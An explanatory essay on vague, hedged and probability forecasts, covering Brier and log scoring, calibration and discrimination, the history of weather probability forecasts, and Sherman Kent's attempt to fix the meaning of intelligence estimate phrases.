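# Vague and Precise Forecasts: Whether Hedging Is Humility or Evasion, and How to Score It

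## Vague, hedged and precise forecasts, and how a probability is scored

A forecast is a statement about something nobody yet knows, usually a future event. Weather services, intelligence agencies, newspaper columnists and betting markets all issue forecasts. Some forecasters say flatly that a thing will happen, some hedge with phrases such as "may well", and others give a probability. The form affects how much an audience learns about the forecaster's doubts and whether anyone can later judge how good the forecaster was.

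A prediction about a central bank can take all three forms:

- "The bank will cut its main interest rate by 31 December."
- "The bank may well ease policy before too long."
- "There is a 60 per cent chance that the bank will cut its main interest rate by 31 December."

A categorical forecast says that something will or will not happen, without indicating how sure the forecaster is. If the forecast is "the bank will cut its rate by 31 December", a reader can mark it right or wrong on 1 January. Without the date, it could never turn out false, because the bank could still cut its rate later.

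A forecast is vague when its event, deadline or likelihood is too unclear for an outcome to count for or against it. The forecast that a central bank "may well ease policy before too long" is vague in all three ways. Easing might mean a rate cut, bond purchases or a softer tone at a press conference, and "before too long" sets no deadline. If the bank cuts rates next week, the speaker seems to have been right, and if it does nothing for two years, the speaker can reply that "may well" was never a promise.

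The 60 per cent version is a probability forecast, which gives a number for the chance of a clearly defined event. On 1 January a reader knows whether the event happened, but cannot mark the number right or wrong, because a 60 per cent chance allows for both outcomes. The reader can instead score the forecast and keep the score with the forecaster's others.

### Vague about the event, vague about the likelihood

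"May well ease policy before too long" is vague about what would have to happen and by when, and about how likely the speaker thinks it is. Forecasts are often vague in only one of these ways.

Forecasts of a vague event can look exact. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists several from 1964 in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, its review of lessons from old predictions. One was "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." It has a window of dates and no hedge, but nobody can grade it without knowing what accuracy counts as reliable. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would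 reach 380 parts per million by the year 2000. A loosely worded forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict, but different readings often give different verdicts.

A forecast can give an exact probability for a vaguely defined event. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In two of its markets, traders had a price but disagreed about what event the contract covered. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, described a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. Earlier the same year, Quartz reported, Polymarket ruled that the American capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro was not an invasion. That contract required an offensive "intended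 to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", a test that depends on what the attackers meant to do.

The opposite fault is to forecast a clear event with an unclear likelihood, as in "the bank will probably cut its main rate by 31 December". Words and phrases such as "probably", "likely" or "a serious possibility" are called verbal probabilities. When the forecasters in Open Philanthropy's old exercises mentioned their confidence at all, they typically used such words. The missing number matters because if half of someone's predictions come true, that is a fair result if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but a very poor one if they were 90 per cent sure.

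Vagueness and hedging are different from uncertainty. A forecaster who says 60 per cent is very unsure of the outcome but has said exactly how unsure, while a columnist who writes "may well" can be privately certain. Much of the disagreement about hedging comes from confusing admitting doubt with refusing to be specific.

### Honesty or escape

In ordinary speech, to hedge is to qualify a claim so as to limit the blame if it fails. The argument for hedging is that elections, wars and economies have causes no one can list in advance, so a speaker who drops the qualifications pretends to knowledge that nobody has. Meteorologists have made a version of this argument. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Allan Murphy, who in 1993 called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", a mismatch between what forecasters believe and what they announce. But Brown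 quotes him in favour of probabilities, which state the doubt in a form that others can check. Open Philanthropy found that turning a loose expectation into an exact statement can take substantial skill and effort, especially for distant events. It accepted that a forecaster might reasonably offer the loose version to convey an expectation, knowing that no one may ever be able to judge it.

The opposing view is that hedging lets speakers collect credit and avoid blame. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run long studies of expert prediction, argued in a seminar (*Edge Master Class 2015*) that prominent pundits have learned to sound as if they are taking a risk when they are not. They describe a vivid scenario, very good or very bad, and wrap it in "vague verbiage". Listeners come away with a picture of what is going to happen, but nobody can assess its accuracy because the pundit has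 given no conditions, time frame or likelihood. Tetlock sees this vagueness as a sensible way to survive rather than as stupidity or simple bad faith, since pundits know the world will surprise them and need to keep their standing with an audience that shares their beliefs. He grants "considerable truth" to that defence. It explains why pundits hedge, but it doesn't help listeners decide which pundit to believe.

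Some critics extend the complaint to numbers. A forecaster who says 60 per cent can point to the other 40 when the event fails to happen, so these critics regard a probability as only a hedge in numerical form. The complaint is strong against a single forecast, but the reply to it depends on scoring many forecasts.

### The Brier score and the log score

Scoring begins once a forecaster has a set of settled questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known (forecasting websites say "resolved"). To compute the Brier score, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the stated probability, and square the result. Lower is better. For the 60 per cent forecast about the bank:

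- if the bank cuts, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16;
- if it does not, the score is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36.

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, certainty in the wrong outcome, scores 1. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Answering 50 per cent to every question therefore always gives an average of 0.25. Anyone with a higher average would have done better by doing that.

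Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the one-term version used here. Anyone comparing published Brier scores needs to know which version each one uses.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Good. With natural logarithms, the two scores compare as follows.

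| Stated chance | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat misplaced confidence. If a forecaster moves from 99 to 99.9 per cent and is wrong, the Brier score barely changes, because it is already near its maximum. The same move adds 2.3 points to the log score's penalty if the event fails to happen, and reduces the penalty by about 0.009 if it does. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens has an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. Metaculus, a forecasting website that bases its scores on the logarithm (with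 the sign reversed, so that higher is better), limits answers on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

### Why it pays to report the probability one believes

Brier worried that forecasters would learn to play the scoring system instead of studying the weather, and he called this "hedging". The word has kept that technical sense. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson say that a forecaster hedges whenever they announce a probability other than the one they believe. Forecasters do this to score better, and the result can be the opposite of hedging in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60 per cent but announces 100 is hedging in the technical sense, even though the forecast sounds bolder.

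A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability believed. The Brier score has this property, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the one announced. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability *q*, for a score of (1 − *p*)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − *q*, for a score of *p*². The expected score is

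*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster's choice of *p* affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. The remainder, *q*(1 − *q*), reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty. Somebody who believes 60 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.24. Exaggerating to 90 per cent worsens the expected score by 0.3², or 0.09, to 0.33, and hedging at 50 per cent worsens it by 0.01, to 0.25.

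The same holds for the log score, whose expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is zero only at *p* = *q*. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the average score is 0.45 for the true chance of about 17 per cent, against 0.54 for 5 per cent and 0.51 for 30 per cent. A score that used the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it, would instead push forecasters towards 0 or 100 per cent.

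Brier said that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would find he was "fooling nobody but himself". The mathematics supports this for forecasters who care about their average score, since they get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a pundit whose income depends on attention has other goals.

### Calibration and discrimination

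We cannot tell from an average score of 0.21 what a forecaster is good or bad at. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that, since a single event either occurs or does not, the difference between a prediction of 0.6 and one of 0.9 appears over many events. We expect about 60 of 100 events given 0.6 to occur, and about 90 of 100 events given 0.9. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies.

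Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose two people forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Forecaster A says 30 per cent every time. Forecaster B says 10 per cent for 60 of the events, of which 6 happen, and 60 per cent for the other 40, of which 24 happen.

| Forecaster | Stated chance | Events | Happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 21.0 |
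| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 54 × 0.01 = 5.4 |
| B | 60% | 40 | 24 | 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6 |

Dividing by 100 gives A a Brier score of 0.21 and B a score of 0.15. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since events happened exactly as often as each said they would. B scores better because B tended to give higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not, an ability called discrimination. B also has the better log score, 0.46 compared with 0.61 for A.

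Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into parts that measure these qualities separately. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the parts are "reliability", "resolution" and "uncertainty", and in plainer words

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency. Miscalibration is calculated by grouping the forecasts by stated probability, squaring the gap between each stated probability and the frequency observed in its group, and averaging the squares with each group weighted by its size. Discrimination is calculated the same way, using the gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency.

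Both forecasters have zero miscalibration. A has only one group, whose frequency is the overall frequency, so A's discrimination is also zero and A's score is 0.21. B's discrimination is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06, so B's score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. Brier gave a similar example in which rain fell on three of ten days. On his doubled scale, a constant forecast of 30 per cent would have scored 0.42, twice A's 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

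Forecaster C sorts the events into the same two groups as B but is overconfident, announcing 0 per cent for the 60 and 90 per cent for the 40. C's miscalibration is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.042, which raises the score to 0.192. That is much worse than B's score but still better than A's, even though A was perfectly calibrated. C's fault is also easier to correct. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. Changing C's 0 to 10 and 90 to 60 produces B's forecasts, but A gave every event the same number, so changing that number cannot separate the events that happened from those that did not. Correcting C's forecasts requires a record long enough to show how often events happen at each probability C announces, and C's next hundred events have to resemble the last.

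Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows the subject. Decker's *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) gives the example of a betting market that puts every team's chance of winning at 50 per cent. Because every match has a winner and a loser, the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices give no information about who will win. A market that named a certain winner each time and was wrong in 1 per cent of games would be less well calibrated, yet its Brier score would be 0.01, much better than the first market's 0.25. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can follow a procedure that guarantees long-run calibration, whatever the outcomes.

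Unlike A and B, real forecasters use many different probabilities, some only once, so analysts usually group nearby ones before comparing them with how often the events happened. Siegert notes that when the three parts are calculated from these groups, they no longer add up exactly to the score of the original forecasts.

### What one outcome can settle

Suppose the true chance of the rate cut is 60 per cent, and one forecaster says 60 while a rival says 90. If the bank cuts, the overconfident rival gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.16. This will happen six times in ten, so the rival is more likely to win on a single question. Metaculus similarly warns its users that scores on individual questions are not very informative and that only aggregates over many questions are interesting.

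The advantage reverses over many forecasts, though slowly. Over a run of independent events that each have a 60 per cent chance, the rival comes out ahead only if more than three-quarters of them happen. The chance of that is about 17 per cent over ten events and less than 1 per cent over a hundred. Luck also makes calibration hard to judge. If 40 events each truly have a 60 per cent chance, we should expect about 24 to happen, but anything from 18 to 30 would be unremarkable. A forecaster whose 60 per cent events happened 20 times out of 40 may therefore be well calibrated.

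A failed 60 per cent forecast adds 0.36 to the forecaster's running total. That one failure doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, or that the critic was right to call the number a dodge. A failed 99 per cent forecast is stronger evidence against the forecaster, because such forecasts should fail only about once in a hundred times. A forecast that something "may well" happen can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a probability.

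Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters answered exactly the same questions. If events happen 1 per cent of the time, anybody who always says 1 per cent will score about 0.01, which looks far better than B's 0.15 but requires no insight into any single case. Open Philanthropy likewise notes that people who forecast sport or weather may have better scores than people who forecast new social movements merely because their questions are easier.

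A long list of questions can be a small sample if many of the answers depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) imagines a contest about American politics in 2025, with forecasts submitted in 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. A contestant could pick one winner and answer every other question as if that result were certain. Half the time, this would fail completely. The other half, the contestant would score very well on dozens of questions after guessing one event correctly, and would be far more likely to finish first than with honest probabilities.

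## Weather forecasts, from tornado warnings to the chance of rain

In March 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day for three months, Finley studied the weather map and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes over the next several hours. A forecast of tornadoes counted as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during that time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

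| Finley's forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Favorable" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "Unfavorable" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley graded "favorable" as a definite forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a definite forecast of none. On that basis, 2,708 of the 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6 per cent. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone who had always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time, without "any study of the meteorological record".

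Gilbert's imaginary forecaster would never have warned anybody, whereas Finley's forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this difference because quiet days far outnumber the others. Gilbert therefore left out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. On the remaining 123 occasions, a tornado was forecast, observed or both, and Finley was right on 28 of them, a ratio of 0.228. Gilbert then allowed for luck. A hundred random warnings would have caught about 1.8 tornadoes, and subtracting 1.8 from both 28 and 123 lowers the ratio to 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (0.549) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm (0.026), for a score of 0.523. Always saying "no tornado" scores zero on both Gilbert's corrected measure and Peirce's. Stephenson (2000),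 in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, tested the same counts with modern statistics and concluded that Finley had some real skill.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought the mistake lay in averaging two different classes of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28 per cent of Finley's "favorable" forecasts and 0.9 per cent of his "unfavorable" ones. "Favorable" was a hedged word, but Finley graded it as a definite yes. If he had announced those percentages instead, his Brier score, calculated from the table, would have been 0.015, against 0.018 for always saying "no tornado" and 0.034 for his forecasts as he graded them. This is the best case for Finley, since the percentages come from the same outcomes used to score them. Still, it shows how a forecaster with useful information could score worse than one with none, merely because a yes-or-no forecast could not express a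 28 per cent chance.

Critics in the following years also noticed that vagueness made forecasts look better. H. H. Clayton observed in 1889 that more specific forecasts are usually more valuable but succeed less often, and that weather services allowed some leeway in judging success. He wanted the services to state that leeway exactly, so that nobody's bias could affect the verdict. Two years later he complained that the usual percentages did not reflect how vague or definite the predictions were.

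### Degrees of confidence

In 1906 W. E. Cooke proposed that forecasters attach a number from 1 to 5 to each part of a forecast. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* (Gill, 2008) reprints the scale. A 5 meant "almost absolute certainty", a 4 meant that the forecaster might be wrong about once in ten times, and a 3 meant wrong about four times in ten. A 2 meant possible but unlikely, and a 1 meant the barest possibility. One of Cooke's forecasts might predict fine weather (5), except for a few light coastal showers in the extreme south-west (2), with a cool change on the west coast (3).

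Anyone who collected the forecasts Cooke graded 3 or 4 could check them, because he gave a failure rate for each of those grades. The other grades were numbered verbal descriptions without failure rates. Historians long treated Cooke's scale as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasting, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that some forecasts included probabilities and odds more than 200 years ago.

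The first recognisably modern probability forecasts may be Cleve Hallenbeck's, described in 1920. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Hallenbeck explicitly tied a numerical probability to a clearly defined event. His forecasts covered the Pecos Valley and came from the Weather Bureau's office at Roswell, New Mexico.

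Most forecasters went on saying "rain" or "no rain". The Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office tried out probabilities in the 1960s, and Stallard explained the older habit in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. Forecasters "all too often" made flat forecasts they lacked the ability to make accurately, "to avoid criticism". They sounded sure in order to avoid blame, a motive people usually attribute to hedgers. Stallard also thought little of hedged wording, since some forecasters used "chance" for a 50 per cent probability and others for less than 20 per cent.

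### Hedging to suit the score

Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would game the scoring system. He proposed that an essential test of any such system was that it should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

The percentage of correct forecasts fails that test. A forecaster maximises it by always announcing the likelier outcome. Even in Finley's "favorable" districts a tornado came only 28 times in 100, so a forecaster seeking the highest percentage would stop issuing warnings. Stephenson considers a milder strategy. Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, so he could have corrected the excess by flipping a coin after each warning and withdrawing it on tails. By Stephenson's counts, this would have raised the percentage correct from 96.6 to 97.4 but reduced the number of tornadoes correctly forecast from 28 to about 14. Stephenson notes that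 such hedging can be seen as an optimal adjustment or as "a mild form of cheating".

Asking for probabilities does not remove the problem if the score is a bad one. Take absolute error, the same gap as in the Brier score but without the squaring. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent and announces *p*. The forecaster expects a loss of 1 − *p* with probability 0.7 and a loss of *p* with probability 0.3, so the expected loss is

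0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

This falls steadily as *p* rises. Honesty costs 0.42, while announcing 100 per cent costs only 0.30. The Brier score reverses the advantage:

| Announced chance (belief: 70%) | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (1989), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, point out that under absolute error a forecaster always does best to announce 1 when their belief is above one half and 0 when it is below. They mention this because researchers had used absolute error to assess probabilities. Under this rule, listeners can't tell a forecaster who is 55 per cent sure from one who is 95 per cent sure, because both will announce certainty.

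The opposite suspicion is that the Brier score favours timid forecasters. Wilson notes that probability forecasts which avoid the extremes often score better under squared-error rules. This is true, but the table shows that caution helps only up to a point. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a better score from saying 70 than from saying either 100 or 50.

Early users of Brier's score learned that they had been overconfident. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell 7 per cent of the time when the forecaster gave it a chance below 20 per cent, but only half the time when the forecaster gave it 80 per cent or more. Brier attributed some of his colleagues' resistance to "the disillusionment of finding so little ability" to predict rain with much confidence.

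### The chance of rain

The Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster, began publishing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The Weather Bureau followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and in 1965 it extended them to the whole country. Officially, the number is the probability that at least 0.01 inches of rain (or melted snow) will fall at a point in the forecast area during a stated period. In practice, the reading from an official rain gauge determines whether that happened.

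A probability is more useful than a flat "rain" because listeners can choose their own threshold for acting. Gill gives the example of a farmer who needs some rain after spreading fertiliser and so waits until the chance is at least 80 per cent. An emergency agency may start evacuating when the chance of destructive winds is only 10 per cent. A single yes-or-no forecast can't suit both, because the forecaster has to choose one threshold for everyone.

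Stallard's trial ran from February 1963 to January 1965. Duty forecasters in Philadelphia assigned probabilities of rain four times a day, and the trial checked them against the gauge at the airport. The table compares 1,462 forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead with 731 for 36 to 48 hours ahead.

| Announced chance | Rain followed, 12–24 hours | Rain followed, 36–48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
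| 20% | 19% | 21% |
| 30% | 33% | 34% |
| 40% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 52% | 31% |
| 60% | 61% | 52% |

The forecasters' predictions for the next day were very well calibrated. They were also informative, with a Brier score 41 per cent lower than if the forecasters had always quoted the local long-run frequency of rain. At 36 to 48 hours that advantage shrank to 5 per cent, mainly because discrimination got worse, while calibration slipped only a little on average. It rained about a third of the time whether the forecast was 30, 40 or 50 per cent, so the public learned nothing from the differences between those forecasts. Stallard recommended keeping steps of 10 points for the first day and a half and using mostly steps of 20 points after that.

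Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler then ran a series of studies with working forecasters. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) covers 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 forecasters at the St. Louis office between November 1972 and March 1973. Their probabilities for rain at individual gauges were well calibrated. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reached the same conclusion about routine and experimental forecasts of rain and temperature in the United States.

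Later studies used larger samples. Wilks cites a 1985 study by Murphy that covered about 12,000 rain forecasts from six months of 1980. In 2014 Wilks described the calibration of the official forecasts over many years as excellent, and in his own calculations he treated the published probability as the true chance. The strongest evidence he gives for this calibration still dates from the 1980s.

Forecasters now get much of their information from repeated computer simulations. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, runs a simulation hundreds of times from slightly different starting conditions and has more confidence when the runs agree (*'Exact date' weather forecast headlines and where they come from*). If it rains on Sunday in 30 runs out of 100, a forecaster might announce a 30 per cent chance of rain. Recht (2026), in *Matters of Degree*, warns that this step turns a count of simulations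 into a belief about Sunday's weather, and that people accept it as if formal rules justified it. The best check is still calibration, which compares past forecasts with the weather that followed, as in Philadelphia.

### Overstated small chances

Many people get the official forecasts through private companies, which may publish different numbers. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the American broadcaster's forecasts with 14 months of observations at 42 places. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated, but forecasts below 30 per cent were not. Overall, the forecasts tended to overstate the chance of rain.

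Broadcasters have an understandable motive for overstating a small chance of rain, whether or not it explains these results. Viewers who get soaked after a 5 per cent forecast will complain, while those who stay dry after a 20 per cent forecast probably won't. A broadcaster who believes 5 but announces 20 is hedging in both senses, limiting blame and misreporting the belief. This raises the expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.07, so the fault shows only over many forecasts.

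Overstating the chance of rain can still cost the audience money. Wilks describes a standard model in which people should pay for protection against bad weather when the chance of it exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose a marquee costs £100 and rain would ruin a party worth £1,000. The hosts should hire the marquee if the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If the true chance is 5 per cent, their expected loss without it is only £50, but if they believe the overstated forecast of 20 per cent, they will spend the £100. A forecaster writing for AGU (2009), the American Geophysical Union's blog site, described a viewer who had called off two days of golf over a chance of rain that was never above 25 per cent. The forecaster accepted much of the blame, because a broadcast has to be understandable to most of its viewers.

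### What a 30 per cent chance refers to

Listeners can also misunderstand what an accurate number refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in New York and four European cities what a 30 per cent chance of rain meant. According to Gill's summary, most New Yorkers, who had long experience of such forecasts, understood it as a 3-in-10 chance of rain. Most people in the European cities, where probability forecasts were not in use, thought it would rain for 30 per cent of the time or over 30 per cent of the area.

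Gill's own account of the correct answer is a 3-in-10 chance of rain "somewhere in the city". The official American definition is rain at a given point, which is a different event and usually a less likely one. Wilks sets out a model that Edward Epstein published in 1966 to show how far apart the two can be. Circular patches of rain fall at random over a wide region, and *Q* is the size of one patch as a multiple of the forecast area. Then

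1 − P(somewhere in the area) = (1 − P(at a point))^*k*, where *k* = (1 + 1/√*Q*)².

If the chance of rain at a point is 30 per cent and the patches of rain are a hundred times larger than the city, *k* is 1.21 and the chance of rain somewhere in the city is 35 per cent. If each patch is the size of the city, *k* is 4 and the chance is 76 per cent. The chance at a point and the chance somewhere in the city are therefore nearly the same with a broad weather front, but on a showery day a person who confuses them is badly misinformed.

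Professional forecasters have disagreed about this too. Winkler and Murphy report a survey of almost 700 of them in which only 40 per cent preferred the official definition, 36 per cent preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 14.5 per cent preferred the share of the area that would get wet. Some admitted to using their own definitions when preparing forecasts. In the St. Louis trial, the forecasters were good at predicting rain at a point, but their probabilities for rain anywhere in the area were considerably too low.

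Gill writes that many users simply want to know whether it will rain, and regard a probability as an attempt to avoid responsibility and "hedge bets". Rain forecasters can answer this objection with their calibration record, because anyone with the gauge readings can check the forecast probabilities against how often it rained.

### Why weather is a favourable case

Few other forecasters could match meteorologists' record. Meteorologists forecast the same clearly defined event several times a day, and a rain gauge shows within a day or two whether it happened. The forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. In *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), Murphy and Winkler called their field unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail.

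Checking an announced probability takes many forecasts. When the public forecasts were new, Epstein asked how far to trust a forecast of 50 per cent. Before seeing any results, he gave it about as much weight as ten past cases, so the true frequency of rain could easily be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Under his formula, the plausible range narrows to roughly 41 to 59 per cent if rain follows half of the next 100 such forecasts. Narrowing it to 45 to 55 per cent takes about 400, which a national weather service can collect quickly.

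Weather services also issue seasonal forecasts, which take far longer to check. There is only one summer a year, so collecting 400 summer forecasts would take 400 years. In 2009 the Met Office promised Britain a "barbecue summer". The Independent reported the forecast's probabilities as 50 per cent for above-average temperatures, 30 per cent for average and 20 per cent for below average. *Response to Simon Jenkins*, on the probability website Understanding Uncertainty, put the chance of above-average temperatures at 65 per cent and blamed the press department for presenting such a weak forecast as a promise.

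## Intelligence estimates and the words "serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts lack most of the advantages of weather forecasters. Their questions rarely repeat, the most important events are uncommon, and the answers may stay secret for decades. They have also mostly avoided numbers. American analysts chose early on to express probabilities in words, and in 1951 one of them discovered that "serious possibility", a phrase he and his colleagues had all approved, conveyed little to anyone.

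In 1951, Washington feared that the Soviet Union would have its satellite states attack Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with Moscow. That March, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for senior officials. The agencies wrote that they could not tell which course the Kremlin would choose, but that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting, described what happened next in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

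A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" was meant to convey. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his staff had read the phrase to mean something far less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the others spread in between. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

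No attack came in 1951. That doesn't prove "a serious possibility" wrong, but we can score the private estimates behind it. The Board member who thought 20 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.04, Kent gets 0.42 and the member who thought 80 per cent gets 0.64. One outcome can't show who judged best, but the spread in scores shows how much disagreement the phrase hid from the officials planning for an attack and from the Board members themselves.

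### Kent's table of odds

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They began by attaching odds to 11 phrases, then saw that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support or a reader could pick up. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used only five steps. The last column below gives the calculated range for each step.

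| Chance | Give or take | Phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | about 6 | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| 75% | about 12 | Probable | 63–87% |
| 50% | about 10 | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| 30% | about 10 | Probably not | 20–40% |
| 7% | about 5 | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for a 15 per cent chance. Kent himself saw that an analyst who follows the table will call a 30 per cent chance "improbable", which makes it sound negligible even when the event is important enough for a reader to take seriously. He recommended using a few more words in such cases.

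Kent accepted that analysts can't give odds on everything. He thought they could for a race with ten horses, one of which has three legs. Any of the horses might win, but the odds against the three-legged one are overwhelming, and an analyst should say so. With a secretive foreign government, the evidence may show only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. Kent wanted analysts to call such an event "possible", without adding "distinctly" or "serious". The word alone would then alert officials to make contingency plans, as long as analysts had not weakened it by using it for trivial matters.

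The word "possible" on its own is openly vague, whereas "serious possibility" hints at a likelihood without committing the writer to one. Officials did not always accept the distinction. Kent wrote that when analysts tried to say something was impossible to estimate, officials often replied, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Analysts once had to show how a foreign power might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They supplied the figures but printed a red warning over the tables that the figures rested on assumptions.

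### Poets and mathematicians

Kent put himself among the "mathematicians" and called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets", which he admitted was a mild reproach. He thought they had given up on conveying anything more than a general impression. One of them accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision".

Kent's sharper complaint was that analysts, like everybody else, hate making difficult judgements, so they look for an expression that seems to convey a definite meaning but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". His first example was the "serious possibility" family. "Apparently" and "suggests" also worried him, because they hide who is drawing the inference and how strong the grounds are. These analysts were hedging in the ordinary sense, and Kent included himself among them.

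The poets could reasonably defend some of their sentences. For example, an analyst might write that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev "may well have had" some idea in the back of his mind. Changing this to "probably had" would imply evidence that nobody has, and cutting "well" would lose a shade of meaning. Kent answered that "well" suggested odds, which the writer was conveying without admitting it. His colleagues invited him to write something that wasn't fudged.

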